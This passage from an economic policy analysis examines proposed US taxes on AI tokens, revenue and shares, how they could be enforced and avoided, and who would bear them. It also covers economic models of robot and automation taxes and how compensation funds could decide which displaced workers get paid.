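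The bill's spending also suits people who have lost all their work better than people who have lost half of it. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to create jobs in fields such as childcare, housing and local news. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training. Each job must be at least 30 hours a week and include health insurance and paid family leave. A translator with no clients might be glad of such a job, but one who still has half her clients would probably have to give them up to take it.

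Casar deliberately chose jobs over cash. He told the New York Times that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute, and he compared relying on training alone to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic.

### Checking token counts

A provider that charges by the token gains by reporting a high count to its customers and a low one to the tax office. Outsiders can't easily check either number, because a model can split the same word into one token or several, and many models generate long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees. A provider might also run a cheap model while claiming to run an expensive one.

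Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, whose machines run most models, should check AI providers' token counts and report the tax to the government. The cloud company would first compare the provider's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model and language. If that didn't work either, auditors would inspect how the provider generates and counts its tokens.

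Suppose that the standard is 1,200 tokens per request and a provider reports only 700 for each of a billion requests. At $2 per million tokens, a 10% tax would be $140,000 on the reported tokens but $240,000 on the standard amount. Norway has long taxed oil in a similar way, using an official price instead of the one companies report. But AI models change more than oil does. A new model that reasons for longer could use ten times as many tokens per request, and the standard would be out of date within months. A provider whose answers really are short would also pay too much unless it agreed to an audit.

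The first two steps don't work reliably yet, and Irwin and colleagues describe them as unsolved problems. For now, every serious check would need access to the inside of the system, which companies resist because it exposes trade secrets. Google and Microsoft both run cloud services and sell AI, and the proposal puts the same duties on such companies, which would leave them checking their own returns.

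Under a percentage tax, however, the tax office needs technical checks mainly for tokens that nobody pays for directly. When there is an invoice, it can compare the provider's return with the customers' bills. Businesses normally deduct the cost of AI services from their taxable income, so they have good reason to keep those bills.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, which is a more serious flaw for a compensation fund. Brookings' *The future of tax policy* recommends the same exemption, because taxing a company's inputs makes its products less competitive. But under this exemption, the manufacturer that stopped hiring a translator would pay no tax on its AI translations, while a student who asks a chatbot about her homework would be taxed.

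### Ways to avoid the tax

If a company stops buying AI from a provider and instead downloads an open-weight model, which anyone may run on their own machines, there is no sale to tax. Under the House bill, a company that uses such a model to reduce workforce costs pays the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The tax office would have to establish why the company uses the model, which is nearly as hard as working out why a translator lost her job. A client that dropped a freelancer could also argue that she was never part of its workforce.

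Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, together with hardware that reports how its owner uses it. This might detect a bank that runs AI on thousands of chips, but not a small translation model on a laptop. A tax on chips or electricity covers private use better, since it applies to a large data centre whether the operator sells AI or uses it privately, but it also misses the laptop.

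Customers could also buy from a provider abroad. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief warn that taxing American providers would make foreign ones cheaper. That is a good argument against taxing companies by where they are based, but a government can tax sales by where the customer is, as the European Union does with value-added tax. A foreign company that sells software to a French consumer must register and pay French VAT, and a French business that buys from abroad reports the tax itself. Large providers would probably comply to keep their customers, but a small foreign website might not, and the tax office would have few ways to make it pay.

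Bundling is harder to deal with because the seller need not leave the country or hide anything. Suppose an office package costs $20 a month and an AI assistant another $10. The 3% revenue tax on the assistant is 30 cents. If the seller withdraws the cheaper package and sells everything for $30 without a separate AI price, the tax office must decide how much of the $30 is for AI. It could tax the tokens instead, but if a customer uses half a million tokens a month at $4 per million, the 2% token tax on that $2 of use is only 4 cents. Taxing the whole $30 would collect 90 cents, mostly on spreadsheets and email. The law could instead presume that a fixed share of any package with an AI assistant is AI revenue, and the two sides would bargain over the share, much as they bargain over copying in France.

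Sales between affiliates cause a related problem. A developer might sell $1 billion worth of AI to a subsidiary for $100 million, and the subsidiary might resell it from abroad or build it into a product. The House bill includes these sales in the revenue base, but that doesn't settle what they are worth. Multinational companies already argue with tax offices over such prices, and a new AI model has few comparable sales to base a price on.

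Redefining the token is less of a danger to this bill than Casar suggests. If a company makes its tokens twice as large, it sells half as many at twice the value each, so the total value stays the same. Only a tax of a fixed amount per token would raise less. The greater risk is that companies stop selling tokens and charge instead for a finished translation or a resolved customer complaint. The fair market value of a token would then be a guess. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base. That criticism applies more to the token half of the bill than to the revenue half.

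### What digital services taxes raised

The best available evidence on how well a tax on AI revenue would work comes from digital services taxes, which several countries have imposed on the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. Most of these taxes are 2% or 3%, and they cover services such as online advertising and marketplaces. No country has run a token tax long enough to judge it.

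| Country | First year of the tax | Forecast | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2020–21 | £275 million | £358 million |
| France | 2019 | €400 million | €277 million |
| Italy | 2020 | €708 million | €233 million |
| Spain | 2021 | €968 million | €166 million |

The forecasts were poor, probably because governments had little information about what these companies earned from their residents. A fund that promised payments based on such a forecast could have run out of money in its first year. But revenue grew later, and France collected more than €700 million in 2024 without raising the rate.

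The taxes have been fairly easy to administer because so few companies pay them. Britain's National Audit Office found that 18 groups paid in the first year and that five of them paid 90% of the total. France also uses a simple formula to assign worldwide revenue to one country, multiplying a company's revenue from a taxable service by the share of users who are in France. If a platform earns €10 billion from the service and 5% of its users are in France, the taxable part is €500 million and a 3% tax is €15 million. The same calculation would work for AI subscriptions, but it wouldn't help with bundling, since AI revenue is harder to separate from a company's other income than advertising and marketplace fees are.

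The main obstacle to digital services taxes was the United States, home to most of the companies that pay them. It prepared 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, in response to France's tax, but suspended them in 2021. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, which the country's budget office had expected to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. Canada gave up the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India had already dropped its levies on foreign digital companies. Britain and France kept their taxes despite US threats.

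Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that countries introduce them together, perhaps with the EU leading. The American bills don't face this problem because the United States, home to the largest AI companies, can tax them without fear of its own tariffs. Countries whose freelancers have lost American clients may find it much harder to tax those companies.

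### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take shares in companies instead of revenue. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to issue enough new shares to a public fund to give the government half of each company's equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. If it later gave 10 million to employees, it would owe the fund 10 million more. The bill covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as AI models, so it reaches well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

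The government can collect this tax without counting tokens or valuing the company, and share buybacks don't reduce it. Companies could still try to stay below the threshold, but the bill combines the receipts of firms under common control. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business from the rest, which gives them a reason to define it narrowly. The bill also has rules for companies that move their legal home abroad, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Shareholders would probably challenge the tax as a seizure of property. They would have a better argument than Chicago's taxi owners, because the government would hold half of the company.

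Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value, less its costs. A half stake in a $100 billion company would be worth $50 billion, so it would allow a payout of up to $2.5 billion. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so it is unclear where the cash would come from if the companies pay no dividends. The money is meant for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing. People displaced by AI would qualify for the same direct payment as people who were not.

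### Other proposals from Congress and the companies

Senator Ron Wyden's draft would end several tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts. According to Leddy, he wants to give priority to people AI has harmed, but he asked for comments on how to spend the money. A separate bill by Senator Mark Warner would end only one of the tax breaks, the immediate deduction of investment costs. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, objects that ending this deduction would affect the timing of companies' tax payments more than the long-run total. It also warns that companies could build data centres abroad.

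*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use. Common Dreams quotes her listing free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance as uses for new tax revenue. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue, along with federal support for states and cities that hire people who have lost their jobs. A second draft would trigger a government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, so it too would miss the half-employed translator.

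*Kelly Releases AI for America*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, describes an earlier plan in which the senator suggested charges on AI companies' use of power, water and land, or on their windfall revenue. The bill he introduced in September would impose AI and digital advertising taxes on the largest technology companies. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the money would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Freelancers would not gain from the higher benefits unless the law also let them claim unemployment.

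Some technology executives have offered to pay more tax. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, the same as the starting rate in the House bill. OpenAI has proposed higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, possible taxes on automated labour, and a public wealth fund. Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests the highest rate. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he says he would accept a 10% surcharge on token charges, roughly the rate he says employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a fund that Congress could spend only on displaced workers, and the rules for payment would be set later.

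Weinberg's plan does not fix the list of recipients in advance, which is practical because nobody yet knows which occupations will lose most. But a large fund without a fixed list would attract every group that could describe itself as displaced, and the best organised would probably write the rules. India's labour welfare fund shows a different danger, that money builds up and never reaches workers.

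### After the November elections

| Proposal | Charge base | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Token value or AI revenue | Job-creation grants and some training |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits |
| Schatz (draft) | AI companies' revenue | Public jobs for people who lost theirs |
| Wyden (draft) | Data-centre receipts | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI |
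| Salinas | Data-centre electricity | Public lands, housing, clean-up and infrastructure |
| Sanders | Company shares | Payments to all Americans and public services |

Schatz's draft comes closest to reserving money for displaced workers, although it would give them jobs, not compensation. Kelly's bill and the House bill set money aside for workers in general. The House bill's grant rules focus on the kind of job a grant creates, and PRIA's summary mentions no test of whether the person hired lost work to AI.

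By late August, the House bill had gone to two committees and gained a fourth sponsor, Ro Khanna, but had not received a vote. In June, Mollenkamp (2026) judged in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the Sanders bill was unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

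The new majority can give the bills hearings and votes, but Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. He may be more open to public ownership than to a tax. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that he said in June he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them. It also quotes Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, who thought a nationwide shortage of entry-level jobs or large profits at AI companies could make Congress act sooner.

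## Who bears a tax on AI, and whether slowing automation is a cost or a benefit

If Congress enacted one of these taxes, AI companies would probably pass part of it on to their customers, including freelancers who have lost work to AI and now use it themselves. Firms might also automate a little less. Many economists count that as waste, because the tax keeps firms from using the cheapest method, but in some recent models it is a benefit.

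### How buyers and sellers split a tax

Suppose a provider charges $100 a month for an AI service and the government adds a $3 tax. How much of the $3 ends up in the price depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which providers cut what they offer when the amount they keep falls by 1%. The price settles where purchases and supply have fallen equally, which gives:

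Buyers' share of the tax = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

If the elasticity is 3 for supply and 1 for demand, buyers pay three quarters of a $3 tax on a $100 purchase. The price rises to $102.25 and the provider keeps $99.25. Purchases fall by 2.25%, and supply falls by the same amount because it drops 3% for each 1% the provider loses. If customers could easily switch to a free open-weight model, the elasticity of demand might be 9, and buyers would pay only a quarter of the tax, or 75 cents.

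A provider that has already filled its data centres with chips will go on selling even if it keeps less of the price, so it bears much of a new tax at first. Over several years its investors can put their money elsewhere, and buyers bear more of the tax. The formula also assumes many competing sellers, so a few large AI companies with some control over their prices could pass on more or less of the tax than it predicts.

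Digital services taxes offer some evidence of who would bear a tax on AI. When Britain introduced its 2% tax in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown there, and it added 5% in Austria, where the tax on online advertising is 5%. Amazon raised its fees for independent sellers by 2% in Britain and 3% in France, also matching the tax. Google may bear part of the tax even when its fee matches the rate, because it sells most advertisements by auction, and an advertiser with a fixed budget can bid less to make up for the fee. A forecast funded by the technology industry put 55% of the burden of the French tax on consumers, 40% on businesses that use the platforms and only 5% on the platforms.

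Displaced freelancers who use AI would pay part of the buyers' share of the tax. If buyers bear three quarters of a 3% tax, a web developer who spends $3,000 a year on coding tools would pay $67.50 a year. That is a small cost if she also receives a payment from the fund, but many people would pay without receiving anything. If an American tax covered sales abroad, a designer in Dhaka with a $20 monthly subscription could pay up to $7.20 a year.

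### The case for leaving business tools untaxed

The standard argument against taxing AI is that the tax can push businesses into using more expensive methods. Suppose an agency can produce a brochure for €100 with AI or for €103 without it. A 5% tax raises the cost of the AI version to €105, so the agency chooses the other method. The brochure then takes €3 more in work and materials, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed the sale of the brochure instead, it would raise money and the agency would still use the cheaper method.

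Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971) proved a general version of this argument. Even a government that can't redistribute income perfectly should tax what people buy or earn and leave firms to produce as efficiently as they can. According to *Optimal Inefficient Production*, this theorem is the foundation for policies such as free trade and not taxing intermediate goods, which firms use to make other things.

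The proof requires strong assumptions. Firms must compete and make no profit beyond the normal return on their capital, which may not describe the AI industry for long. Doubling all inputs must double output. The government also needs enough different taxes to influence every price separately, including the wage of every kind of worker. In practice, a translator and a plumber who both earn €40,000 face the same income tax, so the government can't use it to help translators in particular. Taxing the machines that compete with translators is a crude way to do that.

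### Why some models support a small robot tax

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) works out when a tax on robots is justified. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $40. If the government gives generous help to anyone who earns $800 a week, a routine worker qualifies by working 40 hours, but a non-routine worker can qualify by working only 20. The tax office sees people's incomes but not their occupations or hours, so the government has to limit the help.

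A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and better-paid ones. Suppose it moves their hourly wages to $22 and $38. The routine worker then earns $880 in a 40-hour week, and the better-paid worker has to work about 23 hours to match that. This gives her less reason to cut her hours to claim help, so the government can be more generous to routine workers.

In a version of the model fitted to American data, the best tax is 5.1% of the cost of robots in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. Older routine workers can no longer change occupation, so helping them doesn't affect anyone's career choice. But if young people expected the same help, more of them would enter occupations that robots are about to take over. The government therefore has to promise to end the tax, although every later government will be tempted to keep it.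 The plan also relies on young people knowing which occupations are safe. This was easier to know with factory robots than it is with AI, which may soon threaten the work that people retrained for. A tax on AI might therefore have to last longer.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without modelling exactly how robots replace workers. Costinot and Werning show that the best tax depends mainly on how robots change wages at different income levels, which researchers can measure. They used a study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, in which one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Their published estimate of the best tax is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value (Dizikes, 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). An earlier draft put it at 3.78% to 6.42%, so the exact rate is less certain than the conclusion that it should be small.

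The best tax rate on robots is small because income taxes can do most of the redistribution while reducing production less. The best rate may fall as robots spread and inequality grows, since one more robot changes wages less when there are already many. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue for a higher rate on the grounds of employment rather than inequality. They estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but taxed software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 reform. A firm may therefore automate a task only because the machine is taxed less, even if a person could do it with fewer resources.

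They would prefer to correct those rates to about 18% for labour and 27% for capital, which would raise employment by 4% and leave no reason to tax automation separately. If Congress won't do that, their second choice is an automation tax of 10.15%, which would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate only tasks where the machine cuts costs by more than 10.15%. Society would lose little output, because the tax would stop only the least useful automation, which displaces workers but saves hardly any money.

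None of these taxes would return much work to translators. If a human translation of a manual costs €2,000 and the AI version costs €100, a 10% tax raises the price of the AI version to €110. The tax would have to be 1,900% to make the prices equal.

### What to tax when wages shrink

The United States gets more than three quarters of its tax revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. If AI replaces many workers, that revenue may shrink just when more people need help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes how governments could adapt in two stages.

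In the first stage, AI takes over much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax. If the translator's client earns more by replacing her, its owners will pay some of the tax when they spend the money. Economists today usually recommend one rate for all goods, partly because income tax can redistribute instead and extra taxes on luxuries also make work less rewarding. Discouraging work matters less once few people work for a living, so a government could tax yachts more heavily than bread.

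In a summary of their work published by Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting AI used by businesses during this first stage. Reason Foundation quotes their warning that a tax on computing resources "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Under the exemption, a manufacturer's customers would still pay tax on its products, and that revenue could help finance a compensation fund. The displaced translator would also contribute through the tax on her own purchases. If she spends €20,000 a year and consumption taxes rise by one percentage point, she would pay up to €200 more a year.

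In the second stage, AI systems run largely by themselves and use a growing share of resources for their own expansion, for instance to build more data centres. A tax on what people consume would then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing resource. A society that takes too many fish this year will catch fewer later, and a heavy tax on AI systems would likewise slow the growth that future taxes depend on. The more people value income today over income later, the higher the right tax rate would be now.

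This plan would keep the state solvent, but it offers little to someone displaced while most other people still have jobs. She would have to rely on general benefits.

### Why firms might automate too much

In all these models, a tax on automation has a cost that its benefits must outweigh. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Falk and Tsoukalas, argues that the right tax would make firms themselves better off, because displaced workers are also customers, and a firm that replaces its own workers takes customers away from its rivals.

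This example uses the paper's illustrative values and assumes a wage of $100 per task. Each of seven firms can use AI to do a task for $30, saving $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of her wage through other work or benefits and loses the other $70. She would have spent half of that on what these firms sell, so together they lose $35 in sales. The firm that displaced her loses a seventh of this, or $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

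Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so here the setup cost rises by $1 with each further task, and the 65th costs $65. A firm acting alone stops at 65 tasks, where the setup cost equals its $70 saving less its $5 loss in sales. If the seven firms decided jointly, they would count the full $35 loss in sales across all of them and stop at 35 tasks.

| For each firm | No automation | Firms decide jointly | Each firm decides alone |
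|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Change in profit | 0 | +$612.50 | +$162.50 |
| Workers' income | $10,000 | $7,550 | $5,450 |

Both owners and workers do worse when each firm decides alone how much to automate. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales as its rivals' displaced workers spent less, and it would give up its own savings from automation. An agreement would not help much, because every member would profit from breaking it and the others couldn't easily see how much it had automated. More firms would make the problem worse, since each would bear a smaller share of the sales lost because of its own automation.

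A tax of $30 per automated task charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose. The gain from automating a task falls to $35 before setup costs, and each firm stops at 35 tasks. But this tax equals the cost of the AI itself. The House bill's starting rate of 2% on the value of tokens would add only about 60 cents to the AI's $30 cost per task, even if providers passed on all of it, and each firm would automate 64.4 tasks instead of 65.

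A universal basic income, the same regular payment to everyone, would not change what firms do in this model. It adds the same amount to their sales whether or not they automate. A tax on profits wouldn't either, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

Payments aimed at displaced workers work better because they make automation less harmful by restoring some of the lost spending. If the payments let workers recover 60% of their lost wages instead of 30%, sales would fall by $20 per automated task instead of $35. Each firm would automate slightly more, about 67 tasks, but the number that is best for all firms jointly would rise to 50. The gap would shrink from 30 tasks to 17, and the tax needed to close it would fall to about $17.

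Severance pay does both, because the firm has to pay it for each task it automates. With $20 of severance per task, firms in the example would automate about 46 tasks. A freelancer's client owes her no severance, but a charge on each automated task, with the money going to displaced people, would have the same effect.

The result assumes that displaced workers' lost spending isn't fully replaced. If owners spent their extra profits on the same goods, the firms would lose no sales. If they saved the profits, interest rates would normally fall until other people had borrowed and spent the savings. The lost sales would then be another pecuniary externality, with no inefficiency for a tax to correct.

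*The AI Layoff Trap* accepts this objection and identifies two conditions under which the problem is real. The first is that interest rates are already near zero and can't fall much further, as in the United States for years after the 2008 financial crisis. The second is that displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. This second condition probably holds for many freelancers, since banks are reluctant to lend to people who have just lost their clients. But the model has only one period and no interest rate, so it can't show how much spending would disappear. Mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits would support the paper's argument, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Displacement has not yet been large enough to test this.

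The case for the tax also disappears if AI becomes so cheap that even firms deciding jointly would automate everything. People without wages would then have no share of the output, so the paper proposes a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Neither policy slows automation before AI becomes that cheap.

### The critics' case

Critics of AI taxes worry most about growth. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ostertag (2026) notes that official forecasters expect American output per hour to grow by 1.4% a year until 2035. In the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. Over ten years, growth of 1.4% a year adds up to 15%, and growth of 3% to 34%. She expects a tax on computing to slow the spread of AI in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, especially among small firms. Even a tax that took a tenth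 of a percentage point off annual growth would leave output about 1% lower after ten years. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is $300 billion a year, probably far more than the tax would raise.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) adds that taxes on AI inputs accumulate along a supply chain. A software company pays more for computing, a translation agency pays more for the software, and a manufacturer pays more for the translation. He also argues that workers would bear much of the tax, because firms would invest less in the tools that raise wages. That is plausible, because a study of American counties cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that workers bore 35% of the burden of corporate taxes.

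Both critics expect companies to move AI investment abroad, and Ostertag points out that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. This objection is strong against a tax on chips or data centres, but weaker against a tax on sales based on the customer's location. Firms that use AI could still move their work abroad, and *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests addressing this through international coordination or border charges, as in carbon policy.

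The critics also doubt that AI is displacing many people. Michel calculates that American workers receive close to their historical average of 69% of net national income. Ostertag argues that most of the income share labour lost in recent decades went to housing rather than machinery. She estimates that labour's share would have to fall five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, while it has fallen about 0.1 points a year since the 1950s.

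These figures address the argument that the government needs an AI tax to protect its revenue, but they are little help in deciding compensation, because labour's share of income would hardly change even if every translator in the country lost all her income. Evidence from freelance platforms is a better guide to such losses. Ostertag's estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

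Low displacement so far may also reflect how few firms use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan cites survey figures showing that 20% of American firms with fewer than 20 employees and 37% of those with at least 250 used AI in May 2026. He argues that the tax system favours AI because a firm pays social security contributions for a worker but not for a machine. He would set a token tax low at first, raise it gradually and apply it to foreign providers too.

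Michel replies that most of the payroll tax comes out of wages, so it does not make workers more expensive to employ. He is probably right about wages that can adjust, but an employer can't take the tax out of a minimum wage. Rajan's argument also doesn't extend to freelancers, since an American client pays no payroll tax when it hires one.

Michel also objects to the estimate of a 5% tax on equipment. He says the tax is so low mainly because firms can deduct equipment quickly, which delays their tax payments, and that they can deduct wages immediately too. But the delay has value, because a firm that deducts a $1,000 machine at once saves $210 in tax this year instead of over several years, and can use the money in the meantime. The dispute is partly over what counts as a neutral tax. Michel wants to exempt the normal return on an investment and tax only profits above it, while Acemoglu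 and colleagues consider a low tax on that return a bias towards machines when labour is taxed more heavily.

The critics' arguments are strongest against a high tax on computing. A 3% tax on AI revenue would probably do much less damage, but for the same reason it would protect few jobs. Ostertag would rather help workers through training and better unemployment insurance, which many freelancers can't claim. Michel objects that AI is too small a base, since even a 100% tax on the $1.4 trillion that one optimistic forecast expects firms to spend on it next year would not cover the federal deficit. But a compensation fund doesn't have to cover the deficit, and 3% of that spending would be $42 billion.

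### Raising money or slowing automation

Reason Foundation divides supporters of a compute tax into those who want to slow AI down and those who want a lasting source of revenue. A tax meant to deter, like one on cigarettes, works best when the taxed activity stops, while a tax meant to raise revenue depends on the activity continuing. If payouts from the fund don't change sales, the example of the seven firms shows how far these aims conflict.

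| Tax per automated task | Tasks automated per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 64.4 | $39 |
| $10 | 55 | $550 |
| $30 | 35 | $1,050 |
| $50 | 15 | $750 |
| $65 | 0 | 0 |

Up to about $32 a task, a higher tax raises more money and prevents more displacement. Above that, revenue falls, but the fund still has more for each displaced person, because the tax in the model applies only to tasks that displaced somebody. At $50 a task, the fund could give each of the 15 displaced workers $50 towards her $70 loss.

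Real taxes don't match displacement so closely. A tax on all AI revenue would also discourage uses that displace nobody. Once the tax had slowed further automation, the fund would take in less money, but people who lost work before the tax began would still need help. A treasury that came to depend on the revenue would have a reason to keep the rate too low to deter firms from automating.

How much a tax slows automation depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person. When AI translates a manual for a twentieth of the human price, a tax at any rate Congress is likely to adopt will raise money but won't bring back the translator's clients. If a robotaxi ride costs $19 and a ride with a human driver costs $19.50, a $1 tax on the robotaxi ride could send many passengers back to human drivers. The fund would then collect little from those passengers, but the drivers would earn their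 fares.

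## Deciding who gets paid

Once a charge on robotaxi rides or AI revenue has raised money, someone has to decide which drivers and translators get it. Fund administrators can require applicants to prove that AI caused their loss, that they belong to an occupation AI has hit, or that their income has fallen. They can also pay everyone without asking for proof. Governments have tried all four approaches, mostly for losses unrelated to AI. Schemes that paid licence holders, dockworkers still at work or registered rightsholders had lists of names to use, but being on those lists did not depend on having lost work.

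### Two kinds of error

Every eligibility test leads to payments to some people who were not harmed and leaves out some who were. Auditors can find the mistaken payments, which are a form of payout leakage. Wrongful exclusions are harder to see because many of the people a fund misses never apply.

Suppose that AI has harmed 300 of a country's 1,000 translators and that a fund has €600,000 to pay out (all numbers are invented). The fund could use a strict test and require documents from former clients, or use a loose one and accept the applicant's word.

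| | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed translators paid | 90 | 270 |
| Unharmed translators paid | 30 | 350 |
| Harmed translators missed | 210 | 30 |
| Payment to each recipient | €5,000 | €968 |
| Total reaching harmed translators | €450,000 | €261,000 |

The strict test gets more money to harmed people, but 210 of them receive nothing. It also costs more to run. If 400 people apply and each investigation costs €500, the fund spends €200,000 on investigations, which cuts each payment from €5,000 to €3,333.

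### Proof of cause

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for people displaced by imports, and for decades it required workers to prove why they had lost their jobs. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official would file a petition about one workplace. A federal investigator then asked the employer for its sales and employment figures and often asked its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning they were an important cause but not necessarily the largest one. This legal standard is easier to meet than a court's usual test of whether something more likely than not caused a loss.

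If the investigator approved the petition, the certificate covered the whole group, so nobody had to show that imports had taken a particular worker's job. Each worker could then apply for training and other help through a local job centre, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's budget request for 2027. People in training could also get weekly payments after their ordinary unemployment insurance ran out.

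An investigation works best for a factory, which has one employer, a known list of customers and a product that appears in trade statistics. A freelance translator has no such workplace, so an investigator would have to ask each of her clients about jobs they never advertised.

Even among factory workers, TAA reached few of the people that imports had hurt. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) studied American local labour markets that faced growing competition from China between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly government payments rose by about $58 per resident, but only 23 cents of that came from TAA. Disability insurance accounted for more than thirty times as much. Many displaced workers evidently ended up in programmes where eligibility did not depend on imports.

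Those who did get into TAA may have gained a lot. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018) uses the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others and that the department assigned cases to them more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 75 of 100 similar petitions and a strict one approves 60. If workers in the lenient investigator's cases earn $7,500 more on average over ten years, the difference must come from the extra 15% who got approval, which works out to $50,000 each.

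Hyman's actual estimate, from the records of more than 300,000 workers, was also about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, and by the tenth year their annual advantage had disappeared. This result is better than those in the training reviews Pombo cites and in a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, in which TAA participants earned about $3,300 less than similar unemployed people in the fourth year. Hyman's method is more convincing because that evaluation compared people who had chosen to join with people who had not, but his estimate applies only to borderline petitions.

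The same differences between investigators expose a weakness in the test. Workers with similar cases got different answers depending on the investigator, even though investigators had company records and trade statistics. Decisions about AI and freelancers would rest on much less evidence.

The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) since 1 July 2022, when the program's phase-out began under a 2015 law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for an investigation, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) proposes commitment, speed and agency as principles for helping people displaced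 by AI, and the workers covered by those petitions have had neither commitment nor speed.

A bill introduced in the U.S. House in March 2026 would revive TAA and let a single worker file a petition. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending the programme to job losses caused by automation. Under its plan, the Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations and consider it together with information about the particular job loss. An applicant from a listed occupation would have less to prove, but the department would have to update the list as AI improved.

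### Membership of an occupation

Germany already uses occupation to decide who may join the Künstlersozialkasse (KSK), which brings self-employed artists and writers into public pension, health and long-term care insurance. Members must do creative or journalistic work for a living and normally earn more than €3,900 a year from it. They do not have to show any loss. The KSK had about 30,000 members in 1987 and almost 186,000 at the end of 2025.

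Members of the Künstlersozialkasse (KSK), Germany's social insurance fund for artists and writers, pay half of the contributions, as employees do. Firms that buy creative work pay 30% through a levy, and the federal government pays 20%, according to *Verfassungsrechtliche Beurteilung der Künstlersozialabgabe als Sozialversicherungsbeitrag und als Sonderabgabe* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service. The government's share makes up for customers who owe no levy, such as a private collector who buys a painting, so in this respect the KSK already deals with a missing counterparty.

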